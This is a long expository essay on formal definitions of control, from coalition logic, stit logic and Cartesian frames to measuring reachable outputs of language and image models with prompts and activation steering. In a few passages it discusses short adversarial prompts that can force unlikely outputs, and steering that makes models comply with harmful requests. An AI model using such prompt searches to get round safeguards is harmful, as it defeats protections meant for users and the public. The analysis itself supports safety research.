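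The two approaches disagree more deeply about the guard who cuts the power if the curator looks as though she wants the robot in the Shop. The Shop is reachable according to the table but not available to her. A control theorist could correct the table by including the guard's reaction, but the state would then have to record what the curator seems to want. That would bring her desires back into the theory as part of the system she is trying to control.

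## What a controller can guarantee and what it must know

Suppose a guard might lock the door between the Hall and the Shop. It is still possible for the curator to move the museum robot from the Hall to the Shop, because it will go there if she presses right and the door is open, but she can't guarantee that it will get there.

To separate the two senses, let *a* be one of the controller's inputs, *e* one way the environment might behave, *a* · *e* the result, and *S* the set of results that count as success. In the weaker sense, some input leads to success for at least one behaviour of the environment (∃*a* ∃*e*: *a* · *e* ∈ *S*). In the stronger sense, some input leads to success whatever the environment does (∃*a* ∀*e*: *a* · *e* ∈ *S*). The reachable sets of control theory don't separate these senses, because their definition assumes that each input has only one possible result. The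 weaker sense is too weak for control because it includes success that depends on luck, such as getting rich from a lottery ticket.

The order of "some" and "whatever" matters too. Suppose the guard always locks exactly one of the Hall's two doors, and the curator just wants the robot out of the Hall. Whichever door he locks, one of her buttons works (∀*e* ∃*a*). But neither button works in both cases, so she can't guarantee success unless she knows which door is locked when she presses.

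### Guarantees in coalition logic

*A Modal Logic for Coalitional Power in Games* (Pauly, 2002) builds a logic around the stronger sense. Pauly thought earlier logics of action considered agents too much in isolation. If one agent can bring about one state and a second can bring about another, we can't use those logics to work out what happens when both act at once. In Pauly's models, every state comes with a game in which all the players choose simultaneously, and their choices together determine the next state. The players could include a guard or the weather.

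The formula [*C*]*φ* means that the coalition *C*, which may have only one member, can bring about *φ*. It is true at a state if and only if the members of *C* have a joint choice after which *φ* holds, whatever the other players choose:

[*C*]*φ* is true if and only if ∃*σ*<sub>*C*</sub> ∀*σ*<sub>others</sub>: *φ* holds at *o*(*σ*<sub>*C*</sub>, *σ*<sub>others</sub>).

Here *σ*<sub>*C*</sub> is the coalition's joint choice and *o* gives the state that results from everyone's choices.

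The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasoning About Power in Games* (2017) illustrates this with the Council of the European Economic Community under the Treaty of Rome. France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A proposal from the Commission needed 12 votes. No country could guarantee any outcome alone, but the three largest could together guarantee whatever they agreed on. Luxembourg's vote never made a difference to these proposals, because all the other countries had an even number of votes and any coalition without Luxembourg therefore had at least 12 votes or at most ten. Other proposals needed 12 votes from at least four countries, so Luxembourg could make a difference as the fourth country.

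Agents can combine guarantees of this kind. If the curator can guarantee that the robot is in the Gallery and an electrician can guarantee that the lights are on, together they can guarantee both, because each one's choice works whatever the other does. This assumes that any choice the curator can make is compatible with any choice the electrician can make, which is false if both need the only key to a cupboard. *A minimal coalition logic* (2024) identifies this as one of three assumptions behind Pauly's logic and shows how to do without them. The other two are that every coalition always has some joint action available and that everyone's choices together fix a unique outcome. The last is false for a writing assistant that picks its words partly at random, unless we count chance as another player.

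Coalition logic is unsuitable as a definition of control because, in it, every coalition can guarantee whatever is going to happen anyway. For example, [curator](the sun rises) is true.

### Seeing to it that

Another family of logics, called stit logics (from "seeing to it that"), deals with this directly. They represent time as a branching tree in which several complete courses of events, or histories, pass through each moment. An agent's choice at a moment rules out some of these histories but usually leaves several open.

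Ruhr University Bochum's *Session 9*, a set of course notes, compares two versions. In the simpler one, an agent *α* sees to it that *A* if and only if *A* is true in every history that her choice leaves open. In symbols, where *m* is the moment, *h* the actual history and |*A*|<sub>*m*</sub> the set of histories through *m* in which *A* is true:

[*α* cstit: *A*] is true at *m*/*h* if and only if choice<sub>*α*</sub><sup>*m*</sup>(*h*) ⊆ |*A*|<sub>*m*</sub>.

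If it is going to rain in every history, then it rains in every history the agent's choice leaves open, so she sees to it that it rains. The deliberative version, which Belnap and Horty (1995) studied in *The deliberative stit*, avoids this result by adding that *A* could have turned out false:

[*α* dstit: *A*] is true at *m*/*h* if and only if [*α* cstit: *A*] is true there and *A* is false in some history through *m*.

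The added condition is needed because an agent has no choice about something that circumstances already make necessary. Chin and colleagues' proviso that success must not be a foregone conclusion serves the same purpose. Under this condition, the curator can see to it that the robot is in the Gallery and the sun rises, without seeing to it that the sun rises. This looks odd at first but seems right, since only the robot's location depended on her.

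These formulas describe what an agent is doing. She can do something if she does it in some history through the moment (◇[*α* dstit: *A*]). An agent refrains from seeing to something if she doesn't see to it but could have, and the Ruhr University Bochum notes prove that she can see to something exactly when she can also refrain from seeing to it.

But refraining is weaker than preventing. Suppose again that the guard may lock the door to the Shop. If the curator presses left in the Hall, she sees to it that the robot does not go to the Shop. She can refrain from this by pressing right, but then the guard determines whether the robot gets in. She can guarantee that the robot stays out but not that it goes in, so it would be misleading to say that she controls whether it goes to the Shop.

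### The umbrella and the rain

Garrabrant (2020), in *Cartesian Frames*, requires both guarantees for control. A Cartesian frame has a set *A* of options for the agent, a set *E* of options for the environment, and a map that assigns a possible world *a* · *e* to each pair. It contains no desires and no time. A property of the world, such as "the agent has an umbrella", is a set *S* of possible worlds. Garrabrant then defines three terms:

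- *S* is ensurable if some option puts the world in *S* whatever the environment does (∃*a* ∀*e*: *a* · *e* ∈ *S*).
- *S* is preventable if some option keeps the world out of *S* whatever the environment does (∃*a* ∀*e*: *a* · *e* ∉ *S*).
- *S* is controllable if it is both ensurable and preventable.

In his example, the environment is either rain or sun. At first the agent has only the two options in the top rows of this table.

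| Option | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Carry an umbrella | umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |
| Leave it at home | no umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |
| Carry it only if it rains | umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |
| Carry it only if it is sunny | no umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |

A property is ensurable if it contains every world in some row. With two options, the agent can ensure seven properties, but only two are controllable: having an umbrella and not having one. Staying dry is among the other five, assuming the umbrella works. She can ensure it by carrying the umbrella, but she can't prevent it, because on a sunny day she stays dry whatever she does.

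If the agent sees the weather before she decides, she also has the two conditional options, so she can control whether her carrying an umbrella matches the weather. With only the first two options, one choice matched in the rain and the other in the sun, but neither matched in both. Carrying an umbrella if and only if it rains is a single choice that matches in both. The curator would gain the same kind of option by finding out which door the guard had locked.

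The definitions don't determine which options are basic and which are policies built from them. The first two may seem basic, but *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* points out that we could equally treat matching and not matching the weather as basic, and always carrying the umbrella as a policy built from those.

### Observing and controlling the same fact

Garrabrant defines observation by what an agent can base her choices on. She can observe *S* if, for any two of her options *a*<sub>0</sub> and *a*<sub>1</sub>, she has another option that gives the same result as *a*<sub>0</sub> whenever the world is in *S* and the same result as *a*<sub>1</sub> whenever it is not. With all four options, the agent can observe whether it is raining, but with just the first two she can observe only trivial facts.

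He proves that no agent can both observe and control the same fact, as long as the environment has at least one option. Suppose an agent who controls whether she has an umbrella could also observe whether she has it. She would then need an option that gives the result of leaving it at home if she has it, and the result of carrying it if she doesn't. If this option gave her an umbrella in the rain, its result would have to match leaving it at home, so she wouldn't have one. If it didn't give her an umbrella, its result would have to match carrying it, so she would have one. Both cases are contradictory, so no such option exists.

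More generally, if an agent can observe a fact, each column of the table lies entirely inside *S* or entirely outside it, so the environment alone determines whether the fact is true. If she can control the fact, one row lies entirely inside *S* and another entirely outside it, so every column contains worlds of both kinds. By the same reasoning, any fact she can both observe and ensure is inevitable.

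A thermostat senses the current temperature and affects the temperature a few minutes later. These are different facts, so the thermostat is not a counterexample to the theorem. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* suggests that the theorem may reflect an order in time, in which the facts an agent can observe come before the facts she can control.

The word "observe" is misleading in extreme cases. A bystander with only one option can observe everything by this definition, even if she is asleep, because every conditional policy amounts to doing the one thing she can do. The theorem is therefore about what choices can depend on, and it doesn't imply that powerful agents are ignorant.

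### The safe

Suppose a safe opens only with the four-digit code 4071, one of 10,000 possible codes, and nothing interferes. As with the combination lock, the state "open" is reachable for everyone, here in one step. But it would be strange to say that a visitor who doesn't know the code controls whether the safe opens.

We can describe this with two frames. If the environment includes only what could really happen, the frame has one column, and the visitor can ensure that the safe opens. If it includes everything he can't rule out, the frame has 10,000 columns, and each code opens the safe in only one of them. He can then prevent the safe from opening by leaving it alone, but he can't ensure that it opens. Garrabrant's definitions work with either frame, so we have to specify which we mean.

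*Doing Without Action Types* calls these the causal and the epistemic senses of ability. The visitor has the causal ability to open the safe, because an action is available to him that guarantees it. He lacks the epistemic ability, which requires an available type of action that he *knows* guarantees it. Let *s* be the actual situation, and write *t* ~ *s* if the controller can't tell situation *t* from *s*. (Every situation counts as indistinguishable from itself.) The two senses are then:

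- causal: ∃*a* ∀*e*, *a* leads from *s* to the target.
- epistemic: ∃*a* ∀*t* ~ *s* ∀*e*, *a* leads from *t* to the target.

Control in the epistemic sense requires a single choice that works in every situation the controller can't tell apart from the actual one. The visitor knows that some code opens the safe, but it is a different code in each of the 10,000 situations. The owner knows the code is 4071, so entering it works in every situation she hasn't ruled out. If she forgets the code, she loses control even though the safe hasn't changed.

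The repair depends on what makes two choices the same. Stit logics represent the result that an agent sees to, but not the actions by which she does so. Horty and Pacuit therefore added action types in *Action Types in Stit Semantics* (2017), so that entering 4071 could count as the same choice in different situations. *Doing Without Action Types* shows that a standard stit logic with knowledge can get the same results without action types.

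Whichever logic we use, we can't allow every description of a choice. The visitor knows that "Enter the correct code" would open the safe in all 10,000 situations, but he can't carry it out unless he already knows the code. He can carry out "Enter the code written on the note in the drawer" because, like carrying an umbrella only if it rains, it makes his choice depend on something he can find out.

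A plan with several steps can also make up for missing knowledge. If the safe allows unlimited attempts, the visitor can guarantee that it opens by trying every code, which takes at most about 14 hours at five seconds per attempt. If the safe clicks whenever he gets a digit right, he needs at most 40 attempts. If it locks permanently after three mistakes, no plan works for every possible code, and his chance of opening it is 3 in 10,000. A user looking for a prompt that works is in a similar position, but usually has far more than 10,000 candidates.

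Sometimes a controller needs to know very little. Suppose the museum is dark and the curator doesn't know which of the five rooms the robot is in. If she presses right, left, left, right, the robot ends up in the Archive from every room. But suppose she wants it in the Shop and knows only that it is in the Hall or the Gallery. She could get it there from the Hall by pressing right, or from the Gallery by pressing left and then right. No sequence works for both, because the left button swaps the two rooms, and the first time she presses right, the robot goes to the Archive if it is in the Gallery at that point. If she knew only that it was in the Hall or the Shop, pressing right once would be enough. She needs to know more only when the possibilities she can't tell apart require different actions.

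### The icy road

Taken strictly, the guarantee requirement implies that a driver doesn't control her car on an icy road, because she might hit a patch of ice where the car would slide out of its lane whatever she did. A tyre might also burst on a dry road, so the requirement seems to imply that nobody controls a car.

In an extreme example of this, Garrabrant adds a third possibility to the umbrella frame, in which a meteor strikes before the agent is born. Every row now contains the world with the meteor, so the agent can't prevent any property that includes that world or ensure any property that excludes it. She therefore no longer controls anything, not even whether she has an umbrella.

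One remedy is to assume there is no meteor. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* mentions an operation called "assume", which lets us say that the agent controls whether she has an umbrella if there is no meteor. Similarly, the driver controls the car if there is no ice that would defeat her. People often mean this by control, but we then have to define a normal range for the environment's behaviour too. This approach also treats each possibility either as certain not to happen or as just as serious as any other.

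A strict guarantee also does not depend on how likely each outcome is. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) gives the example of a driver choosing between a highway, which is worth 5 to her in any weather, and a seaside road, which is worth 1 in rain, 5 under cloud and 7 in sun. The most she can guarantee is 5, even if it rains on the seaside road only once in ten years.

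We can replace the guarantee with a probability. An agent can ensure *S* to degree *θ* if she has some option *a* for which Pr(*a* · *e* ∈ *S*) ≥ *θ*. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) extends Cartesian frames this way with a property called manageability, the ability to ensure something with certainty *θ*, provided that other agents behave in particular ways. If the driver has an option that keeps the car in its lane with a probability of 98%, she can ensure this to degree 0.98. For control, she also needs an option that takes the car out of its lane with at least the required probability, and on ice she probably has one.

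The threshold has to be above one half. Suppose a coin toss decides where the robot goes, whatever the curator presses. At a threshold of 0.5, she could both ensure and prevent its going to the Shop, so she would count as controlling it. With a higher threshold, her choice must change the probability of *S*. If one option leads to *S* with a probability of at least *θ* and the other with at most 1 − *θ*, the difference is at least 2*θ* − 1, which is 0.9 when *θ* is 0.95. This requirement also excludes the assistant that writes 500 words 95% of the time whatever anyone asks for.

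Giving up certainty has drawbacks. Someone has to choose the threshold, and any choice above one half is somewhat arbitrary. Guarantees also weaken when combined. Suppose the curator can get the robot into the Gallery with 95% probability whatever the electrician does, and the electrician can get the lights on with 95% probability whatever the curator does. Together they can guarantee only a 90% chance of both.

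The largest drawback is that we need probabilities for what the environment will do. We might get these from accident records in the case of ice. Past frequencies are a poor guide to a guard who wants to frustrate the curator, because he may change his behaviour once he knows her plan. A strict guarantee holds against any opponent, so we don't have to predict what he will do.

Randomising can recover part of this. In the earlier example, where a guard locks one of the Hall's two doors, the curator can choose a button by tossing a coin that he can't see. The robot then leaves the Hall with a probability of 50%, whichever door he locks. If it is still there, she can toss again, and after five attempts the probability that it has left is about 97%, even if he picks a new door to lock each time. These probabilities are guaranteed without any assumption about how he chooses.

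We also have to decide whose probabilities to use. If the code is set to 4071, the objective probability that 4071 opens the safe is 1, but this doesn't give the visitor control. If we use the controller's own estimates, a driver would count as having control just by being overconfident. A better version requires that some single option succeed with a probability of at least *θ* in every situation that the controller can't tell apart from the actual one.

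For example, a driver may be unable to tell black ice from a wet road. Suppose that at 50 miles per hour she has a 99% chance of staying in her lane on a wet road but only a 60% chance on ice, and that at 20 miles per hour the chances are 99.9% and 97%. With a threshold of 95%, she can't keep control at 50, even if the road is only wet, but she can at 20 without finding out which surface she is on.

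## Which outputs of a generative model can be reached

To apply control theory to a language model, we must define its states, inputs and outputs. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and adds one token at a time. The natural choice for the state is the text so far, because the model carries nothing else over from one step to the next. This text therefore determines how likely each possible next token is. The input is the prompt, and the output is whatever the controller measures in the result, such as its last few tokens, its length or the number of invented references.

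Two numbers always describe the cart, but the text in this system grows as the conversation continues. Each new token comes from either the controller or the model, whereas a driver's inputs and the cart's own motion combine at every step. Most assistants also choose tokens partly at random. Researchers can remove this randomness with greedy decoding, which makes the model always add the most likely token. Each prompt then has exactly one result, just as each button press does in the museum.

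### Reachable meanings

In early 2023, the company behind a popular chatbot limited access to it after users led it to write things many readers found disturbing. In *Taming AI Bots*, Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023) asked whether a user's prompts could bring such a chatbot into any state.

If the model chooses its tokens randomly enough, it can produce every possible text, so in the weakest sense every text is reachable. But nearly all of these texts are gibberish, and the chance of getting any particular one is negligible. Soatto and colleagues therefore consider only "meaningful" sentences, roughly those that someone could have written and posted on the Internet. They call a model controllable if, for every meaningful sentence, some input makes the model produce it with a probability close to 1.

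A single sentence is still too narrow a target for a model that chooses at random. If each token has a 90% chance of being the intended one, the chance of getting a particular text of 100 tokens is about 1 in 38,000. But an operator who wants a polite refusal usually doesn't mind which one she gets. Soatto and colleagues define a meaning as a class of sentences that are equivalent under some standard of comparison, and they ask whether a user can reach any member of the class. The standard comes from people who label or rank sentences, and they may disagree about what a sentence means, so whether a meaning is reachable can depend on who did the labelling.

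They conclude that a well-trained chatbot is controllable over meanings, with the user as the controller on every other turn. This conclusion relies heavily on a postulate that, in effect, every meaning has some input that leads to it, which is close to what they set out to show. They also prove a sufficient condition for controllability. Roughly, with the rest of the text fixed, changing one particular token must be able to make the model continue with any token in its vocabulary, and each change must give a different continuation. Changing one word of a long conversation seems unlikely to have this much effect on a real model. Their lasting contribution seems to be the definition of controllability, which requires a high probability of reaching the target and a target broad enough to make that possible.

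### What ten tokens can do

Bhargava and colleagues tested real models by taking a piece of text, choosing a target for the next token, and asking whether any short prompt placed before the text would make that token the most likely. For example, the text might be "The museum opens at" and the target "midnight". Unlike Soatto and colleagues, they also allowed prompts that make no sense to a reader.

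They ruled out one trivial solution, in which the controller types the answer. If she could add "midnight" to the end of the text herself, every output would be reachable whatever the model did. This would be like carrying the robot down to the Cellar and saying that its buttons can take it there. The prompt may still mention the target, because the model still has to produce it.

Nobody can check whether every possible text is reachable from every starting text, as output controllability requires. Bhargava and colleagues therefore define a measure for a chosen list of pairs, each with a starting text and a target. A model is *k*-*ε* controllable on the list if, for at least a share 1 − *ε* of the pairs, some prompt of at most *k* tokens makes it reach the target.

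They set *k* at 10 and tested Falcon-7b, Llama-7b and Falcon-40b on passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia. For 5,000 of these passages, the actual next token was reachable at least 97% of the time in every model. For another 25 passages, the targets were the 75 tokens with the highest probability under the model, and these were reachable at least 85% of the time.

They then chose targets evenly from the whole vocabulary, from the most likely token to the least likely. In Falcon-7b, they reached only 46.43% of these. But some of the least likely tokens became the most likely with a prompt of four tokens or fewer, and among the targets they reached, the unlikely ones didn't generally need longer prompts. So even if a model almost never produces some output, a developer can't conclude that a user would need an elaborate prompt to get it.

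*ε* depends heavily on the choice of targets. For Falcon-7b, it is about 0.03 for the true next tokens, 0.11 for the 75 most likely tokens and 0.54 for the evenly chosen ones. Calling this model 97% controllable would therefore mean little without specifying the targets.

A prompt that works shows that its target is reachable, but a suitable prompt may still exist when the search finds none, because Falcon's vocabulary of 65,536 tokens allows more than 10<sup>48</sup> prompts of ten tokens. The experiment therefore puts a lower bound on the reachable set. It also covers only the next token, and a prompt that produces the right first token may not produce the right paragraph.

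### What a short prompt can't outweigh

Bhargava and colleagues also prove that some outputs cannot be reached, but their proof covers only self-attention, the component of a language model through which nearly all information passes between tokens. Self-attention represents each token as a list of numbers and replaces that list with a weighted average of contributions from the tokens in the text.

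Suppose the prompt comes before a fixed text, and we want self-attention to produce a particular list of numbers for some token in that text. Part of the list that the fixed text would produce by itself may point away from the one we want, and the prompt has to cancel that part. Each prompt token can contribute only a limited amount, which depends on how large its own numbers are and how much the model's weights can magnify them. If the unwanted part is more than *k* times that limit, no prompt of *k* tokens can cancel it.

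The theorem concerns the exact numbers that one layer produces, so it doesn't show that any particular word is unreachable. A model has many layers, and many different lists of numbers can lead to the same next word. The theorem also gives only a sufficient condition for being unreachable, so an output that doesn't meet this condition may still be unreachable.

### Bins and thresholds

Cheng and colleagues, mostly at Apple, estimate reachable sets by sampling, which requires no knowledge of the model's internals. They treat a whole dialogue as the controlled system. Each turn is one step, the state is the text or image the model has just produced, and the input is the user's message. A measuring program converts each state into an output, such as a formality score between 0 and 1.

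A language model can write only countably many texts, so it misses almost all of the scores between 0 and 1, a problem that doesn't arise for the cart. If control required reaching every score exactly, no language model would be controllable on the whole scale, for a reason that no user cares about. Cheng and colleagues therefore allow a tolerance *γ* and divide the scale into *N* bins. With a tolerance of 0.1, the formality scale has ten bins. If the output is already a category, such as "even" or "odd", each category is a bin.

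Outputs that are too rare also don't count. A bin is reached from a starting state if at least a share *p* of the dialogues sampled from that state end in it. The *α-controllable set* contains every bin reached from at least a share 1 − *α* of the starting states.

In their example, a dialogue can open in four ways and the output is the length of a sentence. Lengths 2, 3, 5 and 8 are each reachable from three of the four openings, so with *α* = 0.25 all four are in the set. But the three openings may be different for each length, so there may be no single opening from which the user can reach all four.

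### How many samples it takes

Suppose a bin has a probability of at least *p*. The chance that *m* independent samples all miss it is at most (1 − *p*)<sup>*m*</sup>, so the chance that they miss at least one of *N* such bins is at most *N*(1 − *p*)<sup>*m*</sup>. To keep this below a chosen risk *δ*<sub>R</sub>, Cheng and colleagues require

*m* ≥ max(*N*, ln(*δ*<sub>R</sub>/*N*) / ln(1 − *p*))

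samples from each starting state.

They repeat this for *k* randomly chosen starting states and keep only the bins that turn up from all of them. A bin that fewer than 1 − *α* of the starting states reach should survive *k* of these tests with a probability below (1 − *α*)<sup>*k*</sup>. This gives their second bound,

*k* ≥ ln(*ε* *δ*<sub>C</sub>) / ln(1 − *α*).

Here *ε* limits how much the estimate may wrongly include, with each bin weighted by the share of starting states that reach it. The risk of exceeding that limit is *δ*<sub>C</sub>. (This *ε* is unrelated to the one in *k*-*ε* controllability.) The confidence in the whole estimate is then at least (1 − *δ*<sub>C</sub>)(1 − *δ*<sub>R</sub>)<sup>*k*</sup>.

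For example, let *N* = 10, *p* = 0.05, *α* = 0.1 and *ε* = *δ*<sub>C</sub> = 0.05. The second bound requires 57 starting states. If we accept a 5% risk for each starting state, the first bound requires 104 samples from each. But all 57 reachable sets have to be right at once, and 0.95 × 0.95<sup>57</sup> is only about 0.05. We have to reduce the risk for each starting state to get a useful overall guarantee.

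| Risk per starting state (*δ*<sub>R</sub>) | Samples from each | Samples in total | Joint confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 104 | 5,928 | about 5% |
| 0.001 | 180 | 10,260 | about 90% |

Reducing the risk fiftyfold takes less than twice as many samples, because the risk appears only inside a logarithm. In their formality experiment, Cheng and colleagues sampled 204 dialogues from each of 61 starting states, 12,444 in total, for a joint confidence of 95%. They also checked the first bound on one model by repeating the estimate 200 times, and about 40 samples would have been enough where the bound required 104.

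Detecting rare outputs takes many more samples. With eight bins, a risk of 5% and *p* = 0.001, the first bound requires 5,073 samples from each starting state. Cheng and colleagues give 2,204 for this case, apparently because they mixed two kinds of logarithm. The threshold also has to be low enough for the number of bins. If users requested every count from 0 to 20 equally often and a model always drew the number they asked for, each count would occur 4.8% of the time, so none would pass a threshold of 5%.

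An example from Cheng and colleagues seems to show that the estimate can leave out bins that belong in the α-controllable set, although they state that it never does. Each of the four lengths in the example is unreachable from one of the four openings, so a large enough sample of openings will probably include that opening, and the estimate will leave the length out. The estimate can also include bins that don't belong. A bin with a probability of 4% doesn't pass the 5% threshold, but 180 samples will almost certainly hit it. Including such bins is harmless if we only want to know whether the model can produce an output. But because the estimate can leave out bins that belong, low figures may understate what can be reached from most starting states.

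### Formality, counting and size

In the formality experiment, Cheng and colleagues asked three small open models for a story with a given percentage of formality. Another model wrote each dialogue's opening, and an automatic scorer rated the replies. If a reply missed the requested score, the next message said whether it was too formal or too informal and gave both the requested and measured scores. Each dialogue lasted up to five turns.

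Without examples in the request, the controllable set grew over five turns, but none of the models became fully controllable, and all three tended to write too formally. With five examples of texts at different levels, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered the whole scale by the fifth turn, while SmolLM3-3B covered 57% of it. Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered more of the scale after one turn with examples than after five turns of feedback without them, while SmolLM3-3B covered less.

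The models often overshot after feedback, even though each message contained both the target and the latest score. In one successful dialogue, a user asked Qwen3-4B for 25.65% formality and got a line about being tired of the weather, which scored 12.27%. After a correction, the model produced a complaint about the rain, which scored 25.24%. But when the target was 96.31%, it kept producing variants of a sentence asking someone to proceed to the designated location, all of which scored between 99.6% and 99.7%.

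Success at one task did not reliably predict success at another. The next table gives the share of the scale each model covered after five turns with five examples.

| Output | SmolLM3-3B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formality, from 0 to 1 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Average word length, from 2 to 10 letters | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.61 |

Qwen3-4B did perfectly on the first scale and worst on the second, where it often produced stock sentences such as "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog." Choosing each token at random instead of always taking the most likely one made the outputs more spread out but didn't change the general pattern.

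Among Qwen models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, larger models covered more of the formality scale, but the match between requested and actual formality improved little beyond the middle sizes. Results for models this small may therefore understate how controllable the largest commercial models are. The paper is inconsistent about whether the dialogues in this test had five turns or one.

But even the largest Qwen model missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average. Cheng and colleagues compare this with choosing scores evenly at random, which gives an average error of 0.33. A stricter baseline is a model that ignores the request and always writes at a formality of 0.5, which also has an average error of 0.25 if the requests are spread evenly over the scale.

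For image models, each prompt requested between 0 and 20 objects of one of 80 kinds on a white background, and an object detector counted the results. All the requests started from the same empty state, so the experiment tested only what was reachable from that state. The best of the four models, FLUX-s, had a median correlation above 0.9 between the requested and detected numbers, and a median error of 3.52 objects. Always drawing ten objects would give an average error of 5.24, so FLUX-s clearly responded to the request, but someone who needed exactly seven cups couldn't rely on it. Results also varied widely between kinds of object. The output is the detected number, so some of the errors may be the detector's.

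### Some prompt exists, or sampled prompts often work

Bhargava and colleagues look for a single prompt that produces a given output, while Cheng and colleagues sample prompts from a chosen distribution and measure how often each output occurs. Both use the term "reachable", but they can disagree about which outputs of the same model are reachable.

Only one of the safe's 10,000 codes, 4071, opens it, so "open" is reachable in the first sense. Someone who picks codes uniformly at random will open it 0.01% of the time, far below a threshold of 5%, so "open" doesn't count as reached in the second sense. Cheng and colleagues write that a target missing from the sampled set is unreachable with high probability. This must mean that the sampled inputs lead to it less often than *p*, because sampling from a few templates, however many times, can't show that every other prompt would fail. In the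 formality experiment, they had checked by hand that suitable texts existed for requests at both ends of the scale, so incomplete coverage didn't mean that such texts were impossible.

The operator of the writing assistant could use the sampling method to find out whether she can get a report without invented references. She would sort reports into two bins, "none" and "some", according to whether they contain any. By the first bound, 72 samples are enough for a 5% risk at a threshold of 5%. If she draws 72 prompts of her usual kind and every report contains an invented reference, she can be fairly confident that such prompts produce a clean report less than 5% of the time, but she can't conclude that no prompt would produce one.

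Which sense of "reachable" matters depends on why someone is asking. A developer who wants to be sure nobody can get instructions for a weapon should worry about even a single working prompt, since an attacker may search for a long time. A company choosing an assistant for its staff needs to know what ordinary requests lead to, and has little use for a nonsensical ten-token string that works. The right distribution of prompts for the company is the one its staff would write, which may not resemble a researcher's template.

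The frequency of an output also may not show how much control a user has over it. Suppose 5% of sampled dialogues end with a very informal text. If one prompt in twenty always produces such a text, a user who knows those prompts can get one whenever she wants. If every prompt produces one 5% of the time, her choice of prompt makes no difference. With greedy decoding and a fixed starting state, only the first case is possible, because each sequence of inputs has a single result. With random decoding, we can't distinguish the two cases from the sampled frequencies alone.

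### A die reaches all six numbers

An ordinary die can land on any number from one to six, but nobody can control which one comes up. Suppose we treat it as a generative model, ask it for a number and roll it. Each number has a probability of one in six, well above 5%. By the first bound, 94 rolls are enough to find all six with at least 95% confidence. This holds whichever face starts upwards. The sampling method would therefore give the die full coverage.

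*Coverage* is the share of possible outputs that fall in the estimated controllable set. *Calibration* is how closely the value obtained matches the value requested. Cheng and colleagues measure them separately. For calibration, they use the average error and two correlations. One correlation measures whether higher requests lead to higher results, and the other measures how close the relation is to a straight line. For the die, both correlations would be close to zero.

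Some image models behave much like the die. When Cheng and colleagues requested images with a given colour saturation, FLUX-s and SDXL covered the whole scale, but the correlations between requested and measured saturation stayed below 0.1. The paper's main text says that saturation is not controllable, while an appendix calls these two models "theoretically controllable". The appendix is correct under the paper's definition, but the main text is right that a user could not control saturation in practice.

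A model can also be accurate without being controllable. When asked for an even or an odd number, SmolLM3-3B usually gave the right kind but still failed the test of controllability. Accuracy is an average over starting states, whereas the estimated controllable set includes only the outputs that appeared from all of them. A few starting states from which the model never gave an odd number would remove "odd" from the set but hardly affect the average.

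Good calibration isn't necessary for control either. If an image model always draws two more cups than the user requests, its average error is two, but a user who has noticed this can get seven cups by asking for five. A model that reversed the formality scale would be even worse calibrated and just as easy to control. A controller needs a reliable relation between inputs and outputs, and enough knowledge of it to choose the input. The correlations come closer to measuring how reliable that relation is than the average error does, though a correlation can be high while individual results are too scattered to use, as with the seven cups from FLUX-s.

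Coverage therefore fits the part of Dennett's definition about which states a system can get into, but not the part about whether a user can "drive" it into them. To show that a user can drive a model to seven cups, we would need to find an input that makes it draw seven with high probability, and do the same for the other numbers. This still would not show that people find such inputs in practice.

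### Inputs inside the model

A developer with access to a model's internals can change more than the prompt. As the model reads a text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, and *activation steering* changes the model's behaviour by adding other numbers to them. To make a model refuse more often, for example, a developer might subtract its average activations on requests it answers from its average activations on requests it refuses, then add the difference to its activations as it runs. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) ask whether any prompt could have produced the same activations as steering.

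Mishra and colleagues prove that, under realistic assumptions, almost surely no prompt could produce the same activations as steering. There are only countably many prompts, while activations vary continuously, so prompts produce only isolated points in the space of activations, and steering lands between them. This holds whether the addition to the activations is random or computed by developers in the usual way. Someone could construct an addition that exactly matched the effect of another prompt at one token, but the activations would then diverge at the next. Mishra and colleagues also tried to work back from steered activations to a prompt in three widely used models and found no match.

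If we take activations as the state, this is a clear case of new inputs enlarging the reachable set. Mishra and colleagues sensibly conclude that a safety test in which steering makes a model comply with harmful requests doesn't by itself show that a user with only a text box could do the same.

However, they also say that no prompt produces the steered behaviour, which seems too strong if "behaviour" includes what the model writes. Their proof builds on an earlier result that two different prompts almost never produce exactly the same activations. By that standard, almost any rewording of a question changes the model's behaviour, even if the answer is the same word for word. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a prompt that produces the same text as steering does. Bhargava and colleagues found that very short prompts can have large effects on the next token, so it would be unwise to assume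 that no such prompt exists.

Steering can also change what a model reports without changing the state from which it continues. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) describes a task for distinguishing a changed report from a changed state. A model reads a series of moves and tracks a position, part of which depends on the order of the moves. Because the researchers know the rules, they can work out what should happen next if an intervention has changed the position. In the museum, this is the difference between moving the robot to the Shop and only making its display read "Shop". If the display read "Shop" but pressing left took the robot to the Gallery, it must still have been in the Hall.

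Zhang (2026), in *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models*, defines control for interventions of this kind. An intervention has a *control certificate* if it meets three conditions on a stated set of prompts. The result must be close enough to the target, the model's behaviour on unrelated prompts must not change too much, and the intervention's energy, the average squared size of the changes to the activations, must stay within a limit. Zhang uses a linear approximation to choose where to intervene. A target is exactly reachable in this approximation if some combination of the available interventions adds up to the required change and stays within the energy limit. This is much like Kalman's test with an added energy limit, although the final check uses the real model, which isn't linear.

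Zhang also separates six properties that a single success rate would mix together:

- *Reachability* is how close the intervention gets to the target at its normal strength.
- *Signed reversal* is whether the opposite intervention moves the result back.
- *Dose response* is how the result changes as the strength varies.
- *Feedback controllability* is whether a controller that sees the remaining error can adjust the strength until it hits a requested value.
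- *Off-target preservation* is how little the intervention changes elsewhere.
- *Held-out reuse* is whether it works on new prompts.

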